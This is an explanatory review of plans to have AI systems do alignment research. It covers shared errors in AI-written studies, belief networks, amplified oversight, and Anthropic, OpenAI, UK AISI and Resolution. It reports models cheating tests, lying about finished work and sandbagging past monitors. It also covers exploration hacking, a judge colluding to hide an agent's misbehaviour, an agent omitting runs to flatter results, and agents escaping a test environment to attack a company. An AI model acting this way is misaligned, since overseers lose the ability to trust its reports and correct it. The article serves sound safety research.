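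The value of such a test depends on whether the next model resembles the weaker one in the ways that matter. Knowing Bob is useful because he presumably wasn't behaving well just to get a knife. An AI might behave well in tests for that sort of reason, and Carlsmith agrees that AI systems subverting tests is a crucial problem. According to the note, people's views also depend on how much they think current experiments reveal about superhuman AI and whether they expect models to improve gradually or in jumps. Gradual improvement would favour testing, because each new model would differ only slightly from one researchers had already studied.

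Other sciences have often corrected bad judgments through further research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. The 18 years in between harmed nobody, but a laboratory that trusted a faulty probe for that long could cause harm. Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure may not reveal the mistake sooner.

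### Errors in AI-written studies

Reviewers miss some of the mistakes that human researchers make. Bowkis and colleagues think they could miss more when an AI does the research, even if the AI is not scheming. Researchers have caught current models writing convincing but false proofs and overselling unfinished work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of these errors are relatively easy to catch at present, but they give four main reasons to expect errors that are harder to catch.

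One reason is that training on human approval selects for errors that people overlook. If reviewers mark the agent down for faulty statistics but never ask where the lies in the probe study came from, it will learn to get the statistics right and may keep using unrepresentative lies. This reason has the most direct evidence, from the 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. However, the evaluators in that experiment had only minutes, and experts with several days to read a study might do better.

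AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for, because no human colleague would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The leak could be subtler than a file name, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that a person would not check. If the model in the probe study could tell which questions came from a test, it might lie differently than it would in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024) on models' ability to recognize authors, but their claim that reviewers would miss the resulting mistakes rests on argument. Some of these mistakes should be easy to correct once someone has noticed them.

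Another possibility is that the best alignment research will rest on arguments that people cannot follow. An AI might use concepts that people do not have, or patterns it has learned from more data than anyone could read. It might correctly predict that the probe will work on the next model without being able to explain why. There is little evidence on whether the best research will be like this. Leike would discard work that the AI could not support with evidence, and he thinks alignment research could tolerate the loss. The loss would be very large if nobody could find a solution that people understood.

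The last reason is volume. Suppose that one study in ten has a serious flaw and that reviewers catch 90% of the flawed ones. Then one flawed study gets through for every hundred reviewed, and a hundred get through for every ten thousand. The share is the same, so a larger volume makes each accepted study less trustworthy only if it also makes reviewers less careful. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to feel pressure to work quickly, and they cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. This tendency is well documented, but it is much less clear how badly it would affect expert reviewers of alignment research.

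A single error can do more damage if other research builds on it. People currently choose most of the metrics that AI agents optimize, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start proposing their own. If the agent turned its probe into a standard honesty score, other agents would develop training methods to raise that score, and their results would be wrong wherever the probe was wrong.

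## How can many sound studies add up to a wrong safety judgement?

A laboratory deciding whether to deploy its next AI would have to combine the probe study with many others, perhaps thousands, into one judgement. Even if every study is sound, meaning that it correctly reports its results and how uncertain they are, the combined judgement can be badly wrong when the studies are all uncertain for the same reason.

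### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues call the combined judgement an overall safety assessment. It is a calibrated estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next AI system is to be dangerous, which in their paper means scheming. If a laboratory's estimates are calibrated, about one in a hundred of the systems it gives a 1% chance of scheming will be scheming. The assessment might be a safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion.

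Bowkis and colleagues describe AI development as a chain of agents. People must first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and gather evidence on whether it is scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the laboratory deploys Agent 1, which helps align and assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each agent will be only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can handle the research needed to align it.

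At first, people would assemble the assessment themselves. Later, agents would write more of the assessments, and people would act more like a funding body that reads the results of the research it funds. If Agent 1 will help assess Agent 2, the assessment of Agent 1 also has to include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge Agent 1's research well enough. A mistake in assessing Agent 1 can therefore lead to a mistake in assessing Agent 2.

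The chain could also break because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the laboratory at least knows it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about a laboratory that has failed but believes it has succeeded.

### Ten reassuring studies

Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten might assume the persona selection model, the idea that a language model learns many characters from human writing and that later training selects one of them. If this idea is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

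The paper gives no numbers for this, but an example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. In this example, a model is initially as likely to be scheming as safe, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study had a 0.8 probability of a reassuring result if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, so each result doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, the ten results multiply those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming.

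Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case every study has a 0.8 probability of reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The assumption might be that the model cannot tell when someone is testing it. The probability of ten reassuring results is then:

- if the model is safe: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107
- if the model is scheming: (0.8 × 0.4¹⁰) + (0.2 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.022

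The results favour safety by only about 5 to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 17%. Almost all of the 0.022 comes from the second term, because a scheming model would very rarely pass ten working tests but passes ten broken ones as easily as a safe model does. Further studies of the same kind shrink only the first term, so they can never raise the ratio above about 5 to 1.

| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they may share a flaw |
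|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

The ten results also raise the chance of the shared flaw from 20% to 33%, because all ten are about twice as likely to be reassuring when the tests are broken. The laboratory would therefore learn more from checking the assumption than from running an eleventh study. If it could cut the chance of a flaw from 20% to 2%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 2%.

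Anthropic has checked one assumption shared by different kinds of safety evidence. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike bases his view that models became more aligned during 2025 on automated audits, fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions. The audits and fixed tests could both mislead if models behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic saw early signs that its models recognized tests, and it examined their internals to estimate how much this mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, it found and removed training data that had caused much of the problem. The finished model recognized tests much less often and behaved better, so Leike concluded that recognizing tests had a fairly minor effect. This is good evidence about one shared assumption, but Anthropic could check that assumption only because someone had thought of it.

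### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of shared error. The first is the agents, which may have the same weights, architecture and training data. If one copy does not notice that every lie in the probe study came from a similar prompt, the other copies probably won't either. Agents that learned from the same reward model will also share its biases. The second is the human reviewers, who tend to overlook the same things. The third is the research process, in which studies share assumptions, methods and concepts.

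Some of this overlap is easy to find, such as two papers using the same kind of probe. But studies can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are related. For example, suppose two people each toss a fair coin and a third reports whether the coins match. Any two of these three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Comparing studies only in pairs would miss this kind of dependence.

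The overlap can also change suddenly. Many studies might reasonably assume that a model cannot do gradient hacking, or deliberately influence its own training. If the next model learns to do it, all of those studies become unreliable at once, even though nobody made a new mistake.

A safety assessment based on one decisive experiment would avoid the problem. Without such an experiment, a laboratory could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

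### Pfau's reply to Leike

Leike suggested that laboratories could make up for a model's poor research taste by letting it try many ideas and having models replicate the most interesting results repeatedly. Jacob Pfau, who wrote the automated alignment paper with Bowkis, replied in a comment on *Alignment is not solved* that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, not because individual scientists have great judgement. The field would lose this protection if one model or a few closely related ones did most of the research. Replication by copies of the same model would expose a result that was due to chance, but the copies might all repeat a mistake of judgement.

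Pfau also argued that even crisp tasks such as coding involve far too many small judgement calls for anyone to check them all. He expects models to make these calls less well as they move beyond what people can do. Models currently have plenty of human examples of a clear plot or a well-explained proof, but they will come to depend more on people's ratings, which are a less reliable guide.

Leike agreed that shared errors were a worry. But he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice such errors and adjust the agents' instructions. He also thought most of the small judgement calls didn't matter much. The second point is more convincing if the errors are unrelated and partly cancel out. If every agent tends to leave ambiguous episodes out of its results, each omission may be trivial, but together they can make the model look safer than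 it is.

Human researchers share assumptions as well. Nineteenth-century physicists shared a belief in the aether, for example, and two of the three sources of shared error would exist even if no AI took part. Bowkis and colleagues add that science corrects itself less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. They expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research, and they argue for this but do not measure it. The claim is plausible because copies of a model share their weights.

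### How much diversity helps

Laboratories could reduce the overlap by using different models, methods and reviewers. In the worked example, suppose that five of the ten studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and that each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being false. The chance of scheming would then fall from 17% to about 5%. If each study rested on a different assumption, the chance would fall to 0.6%.

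These gains depend on the assumptions failing independently, which is hard to arrange. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a similar problem in safety-critical software, where an engineer wants to show that a program fails less than once in a thousand uses. The engineer has thousands of tests without a failure and a formal verification that the program meets its specification. With one set of invented beliefs, either kind of evidence alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. The two kinds of evidence overlap because a wrong specification can mislead both the verification and whoever decides what counts as a failed test.

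With other beliefs, adding a successful verification to the tests lowered confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. In the model, verification against a wrong specification always succeeds, so a success raised the probability that the specification was wrong, just as ten reassuring studies raise the probability that a test is broken. Littlewood and Wright did not claim that real experts would hold such beliefs, but they noted that earlier research on backup systems had found independence to be "extremely elusive" and warned that the same might be true of arguments.

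Models from different companies would not share weights, but they learn from much of the same human writing. Agents that read one another's work may also copy its mistakes. Outside reviewers may help more. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

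A laboratory could also trust AI-written studies less. In the worked example, a laboratory that knew about the possible flaw would correctly report a 17% chance of scheming. It would avoid false confidence, but it could not deploy the model and would have gained very little from the last five studies.

### Belief networks

Scalable oversight methods usually break a hard question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods, including debate, can correctly recombine answers that are uncertain for related reasons. They suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks, which some researchers use in safety engineering. A belief network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. Every node has a table of probabilities, and software uses the tables to calculate how evidence about one node should change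 the probabilities of the others. A network for the worked example would have one node for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the shared assumption holds, and arrows from both to each of the ten results.

Bowkis and colleagues take the suggestion from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for arguing that engineered systems are safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended belief networks for evidence that is not independent, but with reservations. They advised engineers to try a range of probabilities and see what changes, and did not advocate settling on particular numbers. They also thought experts could seldom supply all the probabilities a full network needs.

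The same two researchers worked through an example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). Their network covered a program, its specification, its test results and the test oracle, which decides whether a test result is correct. They admitted that the probabilities were "plucked from the air". In the network, faulty software was too likely to pass its tests, partly because the oracle was poor and nobody had evaluated it. Requiring a specification that was easy to test made the results considerably more reliable. The exercise was useful because it identified something worth checking, and that finding did not depend on the exact numbers.

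A carelessly built belief network can be worse than none. Bloomfield and Rushby recount a review by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 ways of putting numbers on safety arguments and got implausible results from all of them. In one network, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the use of a generic network, and say that people have to design each network for the case at hand because a written argument does not record how its parts depend on one another. This is also the main limit on using networks for alignment, since a network can account for a shared assumption only if its designers have thought of it.

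The closest trial on AI used simpler methods. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. They multiplied the probabilities of the claim's seven components, treating them as independent, and found that each would have to be 99.3% certain for the claim to be 95% certain. They pointed out that the components were not really independent, because the same team and budget might cover both detecting the attack and shutting down the AI.

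In that case, ignoring the overlap probably made the result too pessimistic, because the steps all have to succeed and a good team is likely to do all of them well. Ignoring the overlap between ten studies that support the same conclusion makes the result too optimistic. An overall safety assessment would contain both kinds of reasoning, so a laboratory could not correct for overlap by always adjusting its estimate in the same direction. Barrett and colleagues suggested belief networks as a possible improvement but did not build one.

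### Compactification

Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of evidence anyone has to combine. In what they call compactification, an agent periodically replaces a large body of research with a few new studies designed to preserve as much as possible of the original findings. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the original conclusions. More accurate predictions earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to raise. People would then have a few studies to check instead of thousands, and fewer possible connections between them to consider.

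The score measures how well the new studies preserve the old conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If a thousand studies rely on the false assumption that a model cannot recognize tests, a compact version that relies on the same assumption could predict their results very well. Compactification would help if it made the assumption easier for a reviewer to see, but an agent could get a high score without making it any easier to see. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification for future research and do not report testing it.

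They also suggest a more direct test of whether agents can combine related evidence: have them forecast sets of events that tend to happen together. Researchers could score the forecasts against what happened. An agent that did badly would be a poor choice to write a safety assessment, though one that did well might still miss an assumption it shared with every study it read.

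## What did Anthropic, OpenAI and British researchers plan between 2024 and 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both still planned to have AI align its successors after OpenAI's Superalignment team ended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, worked on the oversight that such plans need. In 2026 several of its researchers helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to automate both theoretical and experimental alignment research. The plans differ more over how people should judge AI's work than over what AI should do, and they are vaguest about what has to be in place before people hand more work over to AI.

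### What AI would do

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic and was first author of the sandwiching study, described one version of Anthropic's plan in *The Checklist* (2024). He drew on discussions across the company but wrote that nothing in the essay was a firm commitment and that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman divided the coming years into three periods. In the first, Anthropic prepares. The second, which he called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when AI can replace people in any job they could do remotely, including AI research. The homework is to work out how to align AI much more capable than people. Bowman hoped that automated researchers at about the human level would do most of it, while people stayed well enough informed to trust their own assessment of how it was going. It has to be finished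 before the third period, when AI is broadly superhuman and events move too fast for people to recover from a major mistake. The second period might end abruptly if AI speeds up AI research enough.

Leike's team at Anthropic works on part of the same plan. Anthropic announced its experiments with AARs in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and described them as a way to "scale scalable oversight". The agents would research how to supervise AI, and people would need that research to supervise the agents. This is circular, but people can start with problems whose solutions can be graded by their outcomes.

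OpenAI broadened its goal and set target dates. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He described these goals as the core of OpenAI's research programme.

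OpenAI's Superalignment team had set out to build an automated alignment researcher. The company's new goal was an automated AI researcher, and *Research acceleration* (2026) presented alignment as one of the subjects it could work on. The same system could therefore speed up capabilities research too. If that research is easier to automate than alignment research, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the system might widen the gap between what AI can do and what people know about aligning it.

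Resolution wants AI to do mathematics and run experiments while people decide which theorems and experiments are worth the effort. Its founders believe that models can eventually learn this judgement, but that they do not yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. They expect to start with something like ordinary programming with AI agents, in which people and models gradually build a large piece of work together.

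### What AI was doing by September 2026

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first of its dated goals, an automated research intern. An intern in this sense works on clearly specified research tasks that people assign to it, and can finish some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. Such tasks are near the crisp end of research, and the intern does not have to choose the question or decide what the results imply for safety. The system planned for 2028 would set its own research questions and need less supervision, as Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

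OpenAI's figures show heavy use of agents, but they are less clear about the value of the work. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio compares how long agents ran with how long people worked, so a day an agent spent on a bad idea counts as much as a day spent on a good one. Kahn nevertheless described it as three days of research output.

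OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish, probably including much of the fuzzy work. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

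Anthropic published its own figures later that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They include the 26% estimate for August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Research had sped up less than one might expect from these numbers. In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a large majority of the code merged into its products, but that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two claims are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74).

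OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks. If judging research is one of those tasks, reviewers will come under more pressure as other work gets faster. In its follow-up of November 2026, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI measured output by lines of code changed, research experiments and an index of model capability. These measures do not show how well reviewers are coping, because all three can rise while the share of sound findings falls.

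### How people would judge the work

Bowman called scalable oversight "the central pillar" of aligning the first AI systems able to automate much of research. He named three obstacles: reward hacking, the limits of human attention and, to a lesser extent at the time, scheming. He thought these first systems did not need to be perfectly aligned, because Anthropic would not trust them with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it led to a catastrophe.

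Bowman wanted Anthropic to write safety cases for its most important decisions. The teams responsible for a system would make the case, a separate team would look for weaknesses in it, and the board would make the final decision with outside advice. He thought the most urgent need that Anthropic could not meet by itself was for respected outside organizations that could judge such cases.

Two years later Anthropic announced plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as Claude's share of the research. This would partly do what Bowman wanted, and outside reviewers might not share the company's assumptions. But verifying that a laboratory follows its safety practices is easier than judging whether its alignment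 research is right.

Members of Leike's team described the harder problem in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in January 2025. It listed open problems for researchers elsewhere, not all of which Anthropic was working on. In the team's notation, R is the score a piece of work receives and R* is the score it deserves. A model that can predict where R − R* will be large can raise its score without doing better research.

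The team suggested several responses. Researchers could improve R with a model's help and repeat the process, as in recursive reward modelling. They could also train models only on easy tasks, which people can score reliably, and test whether the models do well on hard ones. Finally, honest answers may share a feature that researchers can recognize inside a model, even when nobody knows whether the answers are correct.

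The third response would be especially useful for fuzzy research, but it depends on tools like the probe in the running example. Anthropic warned that such tools may stop working when they are applied to text the model produces itself instead of artificial examples.

OpenAI has published less about how it judges research. In September 2026 it wrote that people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to train, pause or deploy a system, but it did not describe how they reach those judgements or how much AI help they use. The company gave a fuller account in 2022, when AI-assisted evaluation was one of the three parts of its plan.

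The UK AI Security Institute tried to make the judgement easier by dividing it into parts. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explained how the institute's alignment team would start with the safety case a developer would eventually need and work backwards to the research it depends on. The case's main claim is that a model is safe to use on some range of problems. In Pfau's example, the developer has trained the model through debate, and the main claim depends on three others.

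The first is that debate rewards the right behaviour. Debate is a game, so mathematicians can try to prove that the debaters are honest at every equilibrium, a point at which no player can do better by changing strategy. The second is that training has reached an equilibrium, which takes experiments to establish. A model could prevent training from reaching one through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain behaviour during training so that it cannot be reinforced.

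The third claim is that the model stays safe when people consult it many times. A model that advises on research could give a reasonable answer to every question and still steer people away from one line of work, or leave small openings in the code that it could exploit later. Whenever several answers were equally good, it could pick the one that also served its own purpose, and no single answer would reveal this. The team was therefore looking for a way to train models so that a limited set of tests could not distinguish their choices among good answers from random ones.

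Dividing the problem up lets many groups work at once on more precise questions than "is this model safe?" For exploration hacking, Pfau suggested two approaches. Researchers could make small changes to a trained model's weights and check whether its performance holds up, which might show that training has really settled. Or they could search the model's internals for inputs, close to ordinary ones, that would make it behave badly. He acknowledged that strong results on the first approach were a long way off. The institute wanted to fund as many attempts at each subproblem as possible, and its alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund.

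Pfau hoped that the same subproblems would still matter if a developer replaced debate with another oversight method. Even then, someone has to decide whether the three claims together support the main one, and all three might share a false assumption.

### Theory as a filter

Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and a co-inventor of debate, co-founded Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that approaches alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

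The founders want better reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. Companies get most of their evidence from models that are not superintelligent, and Irving doubts that good behaviour will necessarily carry over. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described an early DeepMind model, Sparrow, that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. He thinks this happened around 2022. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he thinks companies rely on this too much.

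Resolution also argues that theory makes it safer to automate research, because it gives people a way to reject bad work in addition to experiments. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds. For example, an AI agent might propose a new way of training models to be honest. Researchers would use a theory to predict when the method should work, test the prediction, and revise the theory if the prediction failed.

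Two filters are much better than one if they fail for different reasons, and these two often would. A model's ability to recognize a test could have undermined all ten of the reassuring studies, but it would not affect a theorem about debate. A theorem has its own assumptions, though. A computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the last, but a person still has to decide whether the proof's definition of "honest" matches what people care about. The founders partly concede this, writing that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides because their proofs will be about simplified systems.

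One kind of result they want is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely if training is long enough and uses enough data. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, where Resolution does not expect to prove one. It would instead make assumptions about how training works, prove the guarantee under those assumptions, and then try to bring real training closer to them.

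This work is at an early stage. The 2018 theorem about debate assumed perfect players, and Irving says that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight works even in a simple mathematical model of an AI that is superintelligent but fallible. He hopes to give companies more limited results, such as a proof that a particular obstacle makes one training method fail but not another. The companies would then have to test whether the better method works on their own systems.

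The founders also worry about shared errors. They believe that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, almost all of them experimental. Resolution would let several research directors largely choose their own approaches, and would build tools that let a model from one family check the work of a model from another. This should help with mistakes that come from a single model or research tradition. The founders admit that Resolution could also become more uniform over time.

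Resolution has unusually large funding for alignment theory. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, awarded it $160 million. Resolution says $108 million of this is base funding, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. They plan to spend the money on researchers, AI use and small to medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs. The funding doesn't guarantee access to the best models, since companies may refuse to share unreleased systems with an organization that lacks strong security.

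The founders do not promise that this will be enough. They argue that if human-level AI is possible, automated alignment research must be possible too, though perhaps not before the AI becomes misaligned. Even if the AI systems are not scheming, they are not confident that automating the research will work in time.

### What would have to come first

Bowman gave the fullest list of conditions for having AI do alignment research. Anthropic would first need safeguards that could prevent serious harm even from a model trying to cause it, evidence that those safeguards worked, much stronger protection against theft of its models, and preparations for a pause that might cost it a great deal of money. He expected that Anthropic would probably not give models full access to change its infrastructure and code unless it became much better at verifying their alignment.

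By August 2026 Claude was writing most of that code. Anthropic may still have kept the condition, because a model can write code without being free to install it. But the protection then depends on who reviews the code and whether they understand it.

Bowman set a much higher standard for the end of the second period. Anthropic would need to have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment, or a related problem such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction). One reader objected that he had named no concrete research likely to achieve this. The reader preferred to build AI about as capable as top experts, make it trustworthy enough for people to defer to, and wait perhaps five years or more before building anything far more capable. That would avoid the need for a perfect solution, but people would still have to know when an AI was trustworthy enough.

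OpenAI has not set out a comparable list. In September 2026 it wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, and that it could not assume alignment would keep pace. It promised to slow down or stop if it could not make a system safe enough, which leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time. In July 2026, however, it had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

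In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because of its hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI examined, but other models' use rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. The restriction therefore did little to reduce training overall. Restricting one model would slow AI development only if the other models were much less useful, and it would help alignment only if somebody chose to use the computing power for alignment.

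Some of the people behind these plans want a broader slowdown. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. When the podcast host asked Irving when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now", though he thought it would be hard for a company to do it alone.

A slowdown would give people more time to check AI-written research, but they would still need to know which AI they could trust to help. *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, argues that if the best models might sabotage research, a laboratory can either refuse to rely on them and lose an enormous amount of useful work, or rely on them and perhaps never notice the damage. The post presents a pessimistic view of the chances of understanding alignment well enough in time to escape this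 choice, and proposes focusing on catching and fixing misalignment instead.

The worry has some experimental support. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that models could deliberately underperform on machine learning experiments and research decisions without simple AI monitors detecting it. In June 2026 it published a way to test whether training can prevent this on fuzzy tasks, including alignment research.

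## What is Google DeepMind's plan for amplified oversight?

Google DeepMind wants to use AI to help people judge AI work, and then to train AI systems on those judgements. It calls this "amplified oversight" rather than "scalable oversight" because the latter can also mean supervising a large number of outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how amplified oversight fits into the company's preparations for AI that is at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company would try to train an aligned model, starting with amplified oversight, and would also limit the damage that a misaligned one could do.

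### The standard for the overseer

Suppose an AI agent tests a training method meant to stop models from cheating on coding tasks. It reports that the method cut cheating from 20% of runs to 5%, and a human rater has to accept or reject the experiment. But the agent left out every run that hit the time limit, where most of the cheating happened. A rater working alone would probably accept the experiment.

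Amplified oversight aims for the judgement a rater would reach if they understood all of the AI's reasons for its output and could reflect without limit. A rater like this would know that the agent dropped the runs to make the result look better, and would reject the experiment.

This standard works better against deception than against honest mistakes. If the agent did not know that the missing runs were unusual, a rater who understood all its reasons might still accept the experiment. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They treat harm that the AI does not foresee as a separate problem, which they leave out of the paper because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, to make severe harm from it unlikely. That expectation is reasonable for their example of an AI that overloads a power line, because people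 would notice the failure, but a false conclusion about alignment could go unnoticed for much longer.

The standard also applies to one output at a time. Shah and colleagues derive it from a more ambitious standard, in which people know everything the AI knew when it produced any of its outputs and always endorse those outputs correctly. Meeting the more ambitious standard would be enough to rule out misalignment. Judging single outputs is more feasible, but it does not show how the AI will behave elsewhere.

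### From AI help to a training signal

Raters get more help as the work becomes harder to judge. If a program can check an output, nobody has to rate it, and if people can judge it unaided, ordinary RLHF is enough. For harder work, an AI critic might point out to the rater that the agent's log lists 1,000 runs but its results cover only 800. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but they could quickly judge a few lines an AI had flagged.

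Critique becomes debate when the agent can respond, for example by arguing that the missing runs are not evidence of cheating because the model never finished them. Google DeepMind chose debate as its main approach. It was more hopeful about improving people's judgements through debate than about weak-to-strong supervision, which would require controlling how a model generalizes from poor judgements.

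One forum reader objected that debate assumes alignment, because the debaters have to want the truth. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that the aim is to design a game in which honesty is a winning strategy, so the debaters only have to want to win. This answers the objection in principle, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that debate will fail if an honest debater cannot efficiently answer arguments made in bad faith.

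They also describe two problems that better arguments may not solve. An AI may have good reasons that it cannot put into words. For example, the agent might predict from statistical patterns that its method will fail on larger models. Shah and colleagues think oversight should account for such reasons but do not explain how. Raters also have biases, such as a possible preference for longer answers. Developers could avoid questions on which raters are badly biased, or model the bias and correct for it, but both approaches require knowing about the bias first.

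The developer can then use the rater's decision to train a reward model, as in RLHF. But choosing the better of two reports provides at most about one bit of information, however long the rater spent thinking. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest collecting written criticism or rating each step of the work. The rater could approve the agent's design and code but reject its decision to drop the runs, so that training would discourage only that decision.

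### The rest of the approach

An agent could learn to report every run in experiments like those in its training, but still omit runs in others. Robust training means searching for situations where a model behaves badly and training it on those too. There would be far too many of these situations for people to review, so an AI judge that is cheaper to run would rate the model's behavior in most of them and escalate the cases where it was uncertain.

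The judge might be misaligned and choose not to report the agent's bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest using an AI from the previous generation, which people have already aligned, to judge the next. They also suggest testing the judge with planted failures, such as a sound experiment with some runs removed. A judge trying to protect the agent would have to overlook nearly all of the agent's bad behaviour, since catching half of it would probably be enough to train it away or expose the agent. The judge could do this and still pass the test only if it could tell planted failures from real ones.

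After deployment, a lightweight monitoring system would screen the AI's outputs and send the most suspicious ones for more intensive checks, which could include amplified oversight. Raters might eventually use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to check whether the agent's explanation matched its actual reasoning, but Shah and colleagues wrote that this was not yet possible. They also advised developers to train a model and check it afterwards with different techniques, because training against a detector can teach the model to evade it.

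In a safety case, amplified oversight would help show that training had rewarded the right behaviour. Developers would still have to show that the behaviour carried over to new situations. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how to show that training covered enough situations.

### The pace of progress

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI this capable will arrive by 2030, and that AI doing AI research will then make progress faster and faster. They illustrate the second possibility with a simplified model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Then

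dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

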